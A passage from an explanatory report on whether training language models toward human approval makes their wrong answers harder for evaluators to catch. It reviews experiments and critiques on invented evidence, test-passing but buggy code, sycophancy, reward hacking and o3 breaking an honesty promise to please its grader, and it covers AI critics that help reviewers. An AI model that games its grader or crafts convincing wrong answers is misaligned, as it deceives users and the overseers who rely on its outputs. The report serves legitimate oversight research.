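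Readers had three minutes per question. They saw the passage, both possible answers and the model's argument. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could skim it or search for a quotation but could not read it all. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. No rater knew which version of the model had produced an output or saw the same question twice.

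Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted only ratings above 50% as acceptance, so they treated a rating of 50% ("unsure") as a rejection.

A reader earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 otherwise. The programmers' pay also depended on confidence:

| Verdict on a program | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident | $9 | $1 |
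| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A student who thought a program was as likely to be right as wrong could expect to earn $5 on average from a fully confident verdict, $3 from a 75% verdict and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. The payments may have pushed doubtful students into accepting programs that a reviewer at work would have sent back. But they were the same for both versions of the model, so they are a poor explanation for a difference between them.

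### More approval without more correct answers

Each comparison used 250 questions that both versions of the model had answered. The false acceptance rates come from the roughly 100 questions that both versions got wrong. Using the same questions rules out the possibility that errors were harder to catch after training only because the model now failed just on hard questions.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after | Rise in false acceptance |
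|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4 points. Readers judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

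It is possible to work out where the extra approval went. Approval counts all accepted outputs, and the evaluators' error rate counts wrong outputs they accepted plus correct outputs they rejected. The share of all outputs that were both wrong and accepted is therefore

(approval + error rate − correctness) / 2.

With the general reward model, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 percentage points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The same is true of the programs if their correctness did not change at all. If correctness also stayed the same with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and about five fewer correct ones per 100 outputs.

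Lack of effort doesn't explain the rise in errors. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. The error rate also rose for most reviewers, not just a gullible few: 71% of readers when the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, 76% when it was trained with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers.

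With about 100 wrong programs and independent verdicts, a measured rise of 18.3 points is compatible with a true rise of about 5 to 32 points. The researchers' own test, which compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions, gave p = 0.003 for both reading settings but p = 0.049 for the ten programmers, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

Evaluators were also more confident in their mistakes after the model's preference training. Readers more often accepted a wrong answer with full confidence. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and didn't want to vouch for every line.

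### How wrong answers got past the readers

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one story, a doctor examines an alien named Parks and suspects nothing. The correct explanation is that Parks's people have almost the same anatomy as humans. Both versions chose the other answer, that his disguise was too good, and invented a quotation from the doctor to support it.

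The untrained version's quotation ended with a garbled sentence, "You're a human being at all", and the evaluator rejected the argument because the evidence did not support the answer. The trained version put a similar quotation into a short, fluent anecdote. The evaluator accepted that argument and wrote that the evidence "directly states" how good the disguise was.

The trained version also contradicted itself less. Another question was how the robots in a story feel toward humans, and both versions wrongly chose "neutral" over "protective". The untrained version quoted a line about robots "programmed to be kind and helpful", and its evaluator noticed that this isn't neutral. The trained version offered only a passage about machines being predictable and obedient, which its evaluator found relevant and logical.

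In other examples, the trained version took real passages out of context or hid a false step in a chain of reasoning. Wen and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations and don't report how often each pattern occurred.

These examples suggest that the readers had partly been catching bad writing rather than wrong answers. They could spot a garbled quotation or a contradiction without opening the story. Once training had removed such signs, they had three minutes to find the relevant passage among thousands of words. Any method that makes a model write more coherently could have a similar effect, even if it uses no human ratings.

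### A program that passed every test its evaluator wrote

The student described at the start of this report approved a program that passed only 26.8% of the full tests. The program was meant to solve a problem about text editors. Its input is a line of letters, parentheses, and underscores that separate words. It must print the length of the longest word outside the parentheses and the number of words inside them. For `hello_(dog)`, the correct output is 5 and 1.

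The trained model's program goes through the line one character at a time and counts the letters in the current word. When it reaches a closing parenthesis, it adds one to its count of words inside parentheses. It should also add one when it reaches an underscore inside parentheses, but it doesn't. The table shows what happens on three short inputs.

| Input | Right output | The program's output |
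|---|---|---|
| `hello_(dog)` | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| `hello_(dog_cat)` | 5, 2 | 5, 1 |
| `hello(dog)` | 5, 1 | 0, 2 |

The student wrote four tests, all of which the program passed, and was fully confident that the program was correct. A test with two words inside the same parentheses could have exposed the error.

The untrained model's solution to this problem was much worse. It read the wrong line of the input, passed none of the full tests and failed the first test its evaluator wrote. In this case, training produced a better program, but its remaining errors were harder to find.

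On another problem, the trained model's program did worse than the untrained model's, passing 26.8% of the full tests compared with 58.3%. The untrained model's program put its main step in a small separate function, where an evaluator could easily spot the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so its evaluator relied on tests, which the program passed.

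The researchers measured this difference across all the incorrect programs. Those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a program. They were also less likely to contain a line that crashes on unusual input, which evaluators often checked for first.

The training reward explains much of this. It was given only for passing the two simplest tests. The evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which resembled those two but were not used in training.

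### Training on correctness instead

To test whether the faulty reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward, which the reading model received only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the original training rewards. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness better. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't make wrong programs so convincing.

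The comparison is less useful for the reading task because the oracle reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the quality of the model's arguments. Evaluators often found those arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". Rewarding both correct answers and good arguments would have made a better comparison, since developers want both.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a text. An earlier version of the method had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at detecting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared. On the preference-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing.

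The probe's failure could mean that the model has no internal state resembling an intention to deceive, which would be unsurprising if it has only learned to pass easy tests. It could also mean that the probe measured the wrong signal. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) interprets such a failure as a detector not transferring to a new task, rather than as evidence that no signal exists.

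### The story the reward model never saw

Other researchers took the result to describe ordinary preference training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape language models, treats the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as an illusion inherent in standard training pipelines.

That reading depends on the setup being standard. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted in December 2025 and presented at ICLR the following year, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that it was not. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning it with the published code.

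During training, the reward models in the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could score how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it against the text, so they had no way to distinguish an invented quotation from a real one.

The model in training received only the beginning of each story, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions and decide whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. It judged 88.6% of the shortened stories insufficient in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set, which developers set aside to check a model.

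If these estimates are roughly right, the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Training would then have mainly rewarded better-sounding arguments. The critics also found that the published "before" version chose answer B in 88.5% of cases. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

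If there are two possible answers and the correct ones are evenly split, a model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time. The original models scored about the same, roughly 52% before training and 50% after. Their lack of improvement is therefore only weak evidence that preference training fails to improve accuracy, because this model had little chance to improve.

The 86% to 89% estimate may be somewhat high. GPT-4o judged whether the shortened text unambiguously settled the answer, and a text that doesn't can still make one answer more likely. Correctness also rose when Wen and colleagues trained with the oracle reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, the stories or the answer options must have contained some useful information.

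### A rerun with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training. Llama 2 can't take in texts that long, so they replaced it with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before answering instead of afterward, and gave the reward model clearer instructions for judging the argument.

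With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training as the reward increased.

Because several things had changed at once, the critics ran a further test. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full text, at least with this model and these prompts.

Accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the text was missing again. This conflicts with the critics' statement that the missing text fully explained the original decline. Either the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, unless the small original decline was mostly noise. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the critics lacked the computing budget to test these explanations separately.

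The further test by Chandna and colleagues also can't establish that the problem had gone away. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, but unintended sophistry doesn't require accuracy to fall. If reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the arguments may be getting more persuasive without getting more truthful. Checking for that requires human evaluators, and they didn't use any.

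### The reply

The original researchers replied in a statement that the critics published with their post. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because a reward model without access to the article imitates people who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. They compared this to earlier experiments in which human judges couldn't read the whole story either.

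They added that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software. The largest AI companies may be able to afford training on full texts, but many smaller ones can't. They also pointed out that they had never told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that intention is a matter of degree and that the effect on human evaluators was still unintended.

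The comparison between a reward model and hurried judges is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in this experiment had the story in front of them and some used it. One rejected an argument because the quoted passage didn't support the answer. A reward model without the story can never check an argument this way, so it is closer to Peter LoDuca, who signed the *Mata* filing without looking up any of the cases, than to a reader who runs out of time.

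Chandna and colleagues also note that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help. Software marked which quotations really appeared in the story, and in some versions a second debater argued for the other answer.

Still, some raters do behave like LoDuca and never open the source. If developers train a reward model on their ratings, it will miss much the same errors, even if it receives the full text. The experiment represents that situation reasonably well. But the paper called its setup standard and innocuous, and it didn't clearly warn readers that the model and its judge were both missing most of the story.

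An appendix table leaves the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs, so the critics overstate slightly when they say that the paper never mentions these limits. But the table also leaves the story out of the inputs of the model in training, which did see part of it, so a reader would probably take both omissions for shorthand.

### What survives the critique

A claim about what happened in an experiment needs less support than a claim about why it happened. This distinction is useful here. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make it for AI safety research as a whole in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence that Fluri co-supervised.

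The critique does not overturn the finding that readers with the full story in front of them accepted 41.0% or 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% or 70.2% afterward. The critics did not rerun any of the human study, and nothing they found in the code changes what those 35 people decided. Even if the training was badly flawed, the result is informative about human review because it means a model can become better at getting people to accept wrong answers by training against a judge that had no access to the source.

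The cause is much less certain. In the reading task, the training left out most of the information needed to answer correctly, and accuracy improved greatly in the only rerun that included it. The original numbers are therefore a poor estimate of what preference training does when developers give the model and the reward model the full text. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measures how strong those incentives are in practice.

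Reward can rise as accuracy falls even when the judge can read the whole problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge.

Nobody knows whether people would accept a larger share of the repaired model's wrong answers after training. Even if they did, they could accept fewer wrong answers in total, because the model makes fewer errors after training. In the original study, people accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterward. At those rates, out of every 100 answers from the repaired model, they would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterward.

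The programming result has held up better, partly because the critics tested it much less. They read the code and measured the accuracy of the "before" version at 35%, close to the original figure, but they didn't repeat the training. They found that the limit on input length cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions. A similar limit on output could have encouraged the model to write denser programs, which are harder to read. They did not expect these limits to explain most of the result.

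Another result gives reason to doubt that the limits were the main cause. When Wen and colleagues trained the programming model to pass all the tests instead of the two simplest, its wrong programs misled evaluators far less. If that run had the same limits on length, then the weak reward was the main reason evaluators were misled. A model given the complete problem description would still have an incentive to pass only the two easy tests.

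The programming result also has limits. It comes from ten students, the difference barely reached statistical significance, and the reward was a rule based on the students' habits, not a model of human ratings. It supports the fairly specific conclusion that if developers reward code for passing the kind of simple test that reviewers tend to write, those reviewers will miss more of the remaining errors.

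## Other experiments on training models toward human approval

Independent evidence matters more because Wen and colleagues' setup is disputed. Approval training can make wrong answers more convincing only if raters favor some wrong answers, training makes those answers more common, and people judging the trained model then accept a larger share of its errors. Researchers have shown fairly well that raters favor some wrong answers. The evidence that training makes those answers more common is mixed, and there is much less evidence on whether people then accept a larger share of errors.

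### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers usually limit how far a model can go in pursuit of reward. They subtract a penalty when its answers drift away from those of the model they started with, so training tries to maximize

average reward − *b* × (divergence from the starting model).

The number *b* sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed.

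This trade-off has an exact solution. At the best mix of answers, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The gain in reward from such a move is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The extra penalty is *b* times the difference between the logarithms of their growth factors, where a growth factor is how many times likelier an answer has become. Setting the gain equal to the extra penalty gives

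new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / *b*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a hedged right answer to a question 80% of the time and a confident wrong one 20% of the time. Raters like confidence, so the wrong answer scores 1 point higher. If the penalty *b* is 0.5, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, and it becomes the more common answer. The table shows the result for other penalties.

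| Penalty strength *b* | Odds of the wrong answer multiply by | Share of wrong answers after training (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% |

In this example the model becomes wrong more often, which is different from people missing a larger share of its errors. But the same formula applies when every answer the model can give is wrong. Suppose half its wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing, and evaluators accept 20% of the clumsy ones and 60% of the convincing ones. The false acceptance rate is 40%. If the convincing answers earn 1 point more and *b* is 0.5, training raises their share to 88%, and the false acceptance rate rises to 55% even though the evaluators are as careful as before.

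### When training favors the wrong answer

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions for one kind of error. Sycophancy, as they use the word, means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is wrong. (Their formula uses β, which is 1/*b*.)

For a given question, they sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it. They then average exp(reward / *b*) within each group, giving more weight to answers that the starting model produces more often. Training increases agreement exactly when the agreeing group has the higher average. If *p* is the starting share of agreeing answers and *m* is each group's average, the increase is

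*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>agree</sub> − *m*<sub>correct</sub>) / *Z*.

Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training adds little to the rate of a mistake that the model almost never makes. If the confident wrong answer in the first example had started at 1 in 1,000, the same reward would have raised it only to about 7 in 1,000.

With a strong penalty, the group of answers with the higher average reward becomes more common, but with a weak one, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. For example, suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 point, while nine in ten corrections earn nothing and the tenth, an unusually good one, earns 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average reward, so they become slightly more common when the penalty *b* is 5. When *b* is 1, the corrections become more common because of the few excellent ones. Stronger optimization can therefore reduce sycophancy,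 although it would increase sycophancy if the few very well-liked answers were agreeing ones.

A reward model can also favor correction when raters usually prefer agreement. The standard way of fitting one depends on the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one. If they pick it 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But the 1% pairing pulls the average log-odds slightly below zero, so the reward model favors correction. This assumes that the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, which real ones can't.

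### Raters who trust a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many factual errors people find. The researchers had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or cautious, and a baseline group had no such instruction. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the outputs. Hosking and colleagues annotated a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rate.

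| Tone | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they must have missed at least 79% of the faulty baseline outputs, 91% of the assertive ones and 43% of the cautious ones.

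Those miss rates are rough. The researchers checked about 60 outputs for each tone, so the 12.5% for cautious outputs probably represents about six errors. They also knew what they hoped to find, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But neither problem easily explains a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

It is less clear how carefully the crowdworkers checked the outputs. They earned 60 pence per pair, and median pay across the experiments was above £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. Some probably never opened Wikipedia to check the texts. An assertive tone may have convinced workers who did check, or it may have led workers not to check at all.

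Other crowdworkers, who scored only overall quality, gave higher scores to more assertive outputs (a correlation of 0.68). This could partly be because good answers sound more assured. In a separate set of outputs, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusing to answer did. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize refusals more than factual errors.

### Raters who prefer an agreeable answer

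In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, using a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favored truthful answers.

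For a harder test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other defended the misconception. To make the defense as persuasive as they could, the researchers told a model to deceive subtly and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair and were told not to look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

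This experiment is about people who can't check a reply, such as a lawyer with no legal database. The rater was never the person who held the mistaken belief, so flattery can't explain the choices. Raters who preferred the false reply probably found it more convincing. Some of the "misconceptions" are debatable, though. The hardest group includes the claim that human diets have become worse because of processed and junk food, and the researchers warn that a few of the statements they used may be true.

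A newer analysis suggests that people prefer agreement less consistently than this early work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If people mostly reward agreement with users who are right, a reward model could learn something useful from that preference. The preference would cause problems mainly where neither the raters nor the reward model can detect that the user is wrong.

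### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Raters may also hold their preferences loosely. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to justify it in writing. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

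Participants failed to report the switch in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four switches. One had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's name as the "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% measures how often people failed to report that their choice had been swapped. It is not a false acceptance rate, because neither answer in a pair had to be wrong. In about a third of the swapped trials, the written reason still fitted the original answer, so some of these people may have been remembering their choice instead of reading the page. Others may have noticed something odd and said nothing. Real rating systems also don't swap answers, and many keep both on the screen.

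Participants in the same experiment agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when random guessing would have matched them about half the time.

If unstable preferences led raters to make random mistakes, those mistakes would mostly weaken the reward signal rather than make wrong answers more convincing. Wu tested this by swapping labels at random before training reward models. For a small model, the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger model, when about 33% were. With 10% wrong, the small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily overlook.

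A bias that raters share is more dangerous than noise because it pushes training in a consistent direction. Inconsistent raters can share a bias too. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from one analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Noisy labels can also leave a reward model's own biases in place. When Wu made half the labels wrong, so that they carried no information, the small reward model still tended to score longer answers higher.

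### Does training amplify these tastes?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tracked several kinds of sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. Two kinds increased. The model more often adjusted its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it, and more often went along when a user credited a poem to the wrong poet. But it was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

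They also tried a simpler form of optimization called best-of-*N*, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Picking from more answers made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistakes. The same reward model had different effects depending on the starting model and the method, which is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conditions.

The reward model helped filter out misleading replies about the misconceptions, but not enough. The researchers took 4,096 replies from a model told to mislead and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, it still selected a misleading reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the replies was truthful.

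Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction. For each question in which a user pushed a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

The next experiment used best-of-*N* with a separate model. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the rest, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Whether preference training increases sycophancy overall depends on the balance between the two groups of prompts. In the one pair of models compared, the version trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

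The 30% to 40% could be too high or too low. The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone, and reward models may score an encouraging style higher whatever its content. Some prompts are also odd tests of truthfulness, such as a question about the model's favorite color with blue as the suggested answer. No people judged the replies, so the tests can't show whether the selected errors were harder to spot.

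The evidence that training amplifies assertiveness is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

If developers can detect agreement with a false belief, they can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. For the confident wrong answer in the first example, this penalty would be exactly 1 point, enough to cancel the raters' preference. Building the detector is the hard part, because it has to recognize mistaken agreement even when the user only hints at a belief, and training may produce sycophancy that it misses.

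### Models that side with the grader

The formula does not require a model to know anything about its raters, but a model could also learn to work out what its grader wants and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, tested for this.

A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so ordinary behavior can't show which kind a model is. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. If the copies then behaved differently, the model's beliefs about the grader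 were affecting what it did.

One study compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time when documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to do what the documents said the grader rewarded also rose on average over the run, though not equally in every test.

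This result concerns what models aim at and does not measure human error. The graders in the documents were automated, and no person judged whether an answer was right. The result still bears on human review because a model that tries to satisfy a flawed grader has a reason to make its work look correct when it can't make it correct. The experiment did not test whether people would miss more of that model's errors.

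### Are people fooled more often?

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems and asked people with limited time to judge whether the solutions were correct.

A model rewarded only for correct final answers became very accurate, but its solutions no longer resembled human ones and were harder for people to evaluate. This is a reason to doubt that training on correctness alone would protect reviewers. But it doesn't necessarily mean that people accepted more wrong solutions, because someone who can't follow a solution may also reject a correct one.

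The researchers then added a second, smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a person with less ability than the solver. The training repeated the following steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The larger model wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
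3. The verifier trained again on a mixture that included the new solutions.

Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The sneaky solutions also contained subtler flaws, according to GPT-4's ratings of their individual steps.

The sneaky result supports an important part of Wen and colleagues' claim. Training against an automated judge produced errors that people also found harder to detect, even though that stage of training used no human ratings. Kirchner and colleagues write that this transfer surprised them.

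Helpful solutions were also rewarded for being convincing, but a correct solution always earned more than an incorrect one, and people's judgments improved. Rewarding approval seems to be harmful mainly when a wrong answer can earn the reward. However, the helpful model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Its training also depended on knowing the right answers in advance, which is easy for school math but often impossible for the work that people most need to review.

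In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues trained chatbots to change people's political views and checked the chatbots' factual claims. Training that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Wu cites the work as evidence that models with such training can be substantially persuasive. But a change of view doesn't show that someone accepted a false claim, since a chatbot's true statements may have persuaded them while they doubted its false ones. The people in these conversations were also not there to look for errors.

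Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded the sneaky model for being wrong, and Hackenburg and colleagues set out to train persuasive chatbots. Their experiments therefore add little evidence on unintended sophistry. The direct human evidence for that still comes mainly from Wen and colleagues' experiment.

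## Reviewers helped by AI critiques, opposing arguments and citation checkers

Researchers have also tried to help reviewers find errors. Their experiments often include people working without help, so they measure both how much reviewers miss alone and how much of that they catch with help. Much of this work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check.

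Like the colored warning lights in Qazi's second physician trial, the help usually concerns one particular output, or even one line of it.

### Critiques of misleading summaries

In an early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to point out flaws in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They then asked paid raters to list as many flaws as they could find. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore.

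Writers deliberately made some of the summaries misleading by planting errors in them, and recorded the criticism that a careful reader should make. They later judged which of the raters' criticisms were valid. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
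| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The critiques identified about a quarter of the planted flaws that people missed when working alone. Raters who saw the critiques also wrote more criticisms, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so 100 summaries would get about 34 extra valid criticisms and 16 extra invalid ones.

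Without help, the raters missed 73% of the planted flaws, even though they had no time limit and were told to look for flaws. They were also supposed to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have led some to stop too early. A rater who missed the planted flaw may still have criticized the summary for something else, so the 73% is not a false acceptance rate.

### Bugs planted in code

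*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea on code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the programs, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained for this task, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, then to unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

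In one example, a function was supposed to open files only in a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, so a file in `/safedir_private` would also have passed. CriticGPT flagged this bug, but it also flagged as a problem that the code could open files only for reading, although the task required nothing more.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote substantially more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews in 60.4% of comparisons on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself. The assisted reviews contained more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs than unaided ones, but fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews, because contractors often deleted its suggestions.

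ChatGPT's own errors are a poor sample of what people miss, because a rater had already caught each one. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but a model might not make such mistakes. Neither set can therefore show how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary code review.

Another test used real training data, most of it unrelated to code. Researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers this severely 6% of the time.

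Some of that gap may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of the second raters may also have believed false critiques. Still, developers use ratings of this kind for preference training, so any errors the first raters missed could have passed into the model.

An AI critic can help reviewers only with errors it can find. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. AI critiques did not significantly change their accuracy, because the critics could not find the bugs either.

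In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a newer OpenAI code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs, and they call CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than it did without them. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments, but this is only a rough measure of accuracy because they can ignore correct comments or act on wrong ones.

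The researchers accept that this reviewer will miss some bugs because they want programmers to keep using it. They want each comment to have a high value of

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

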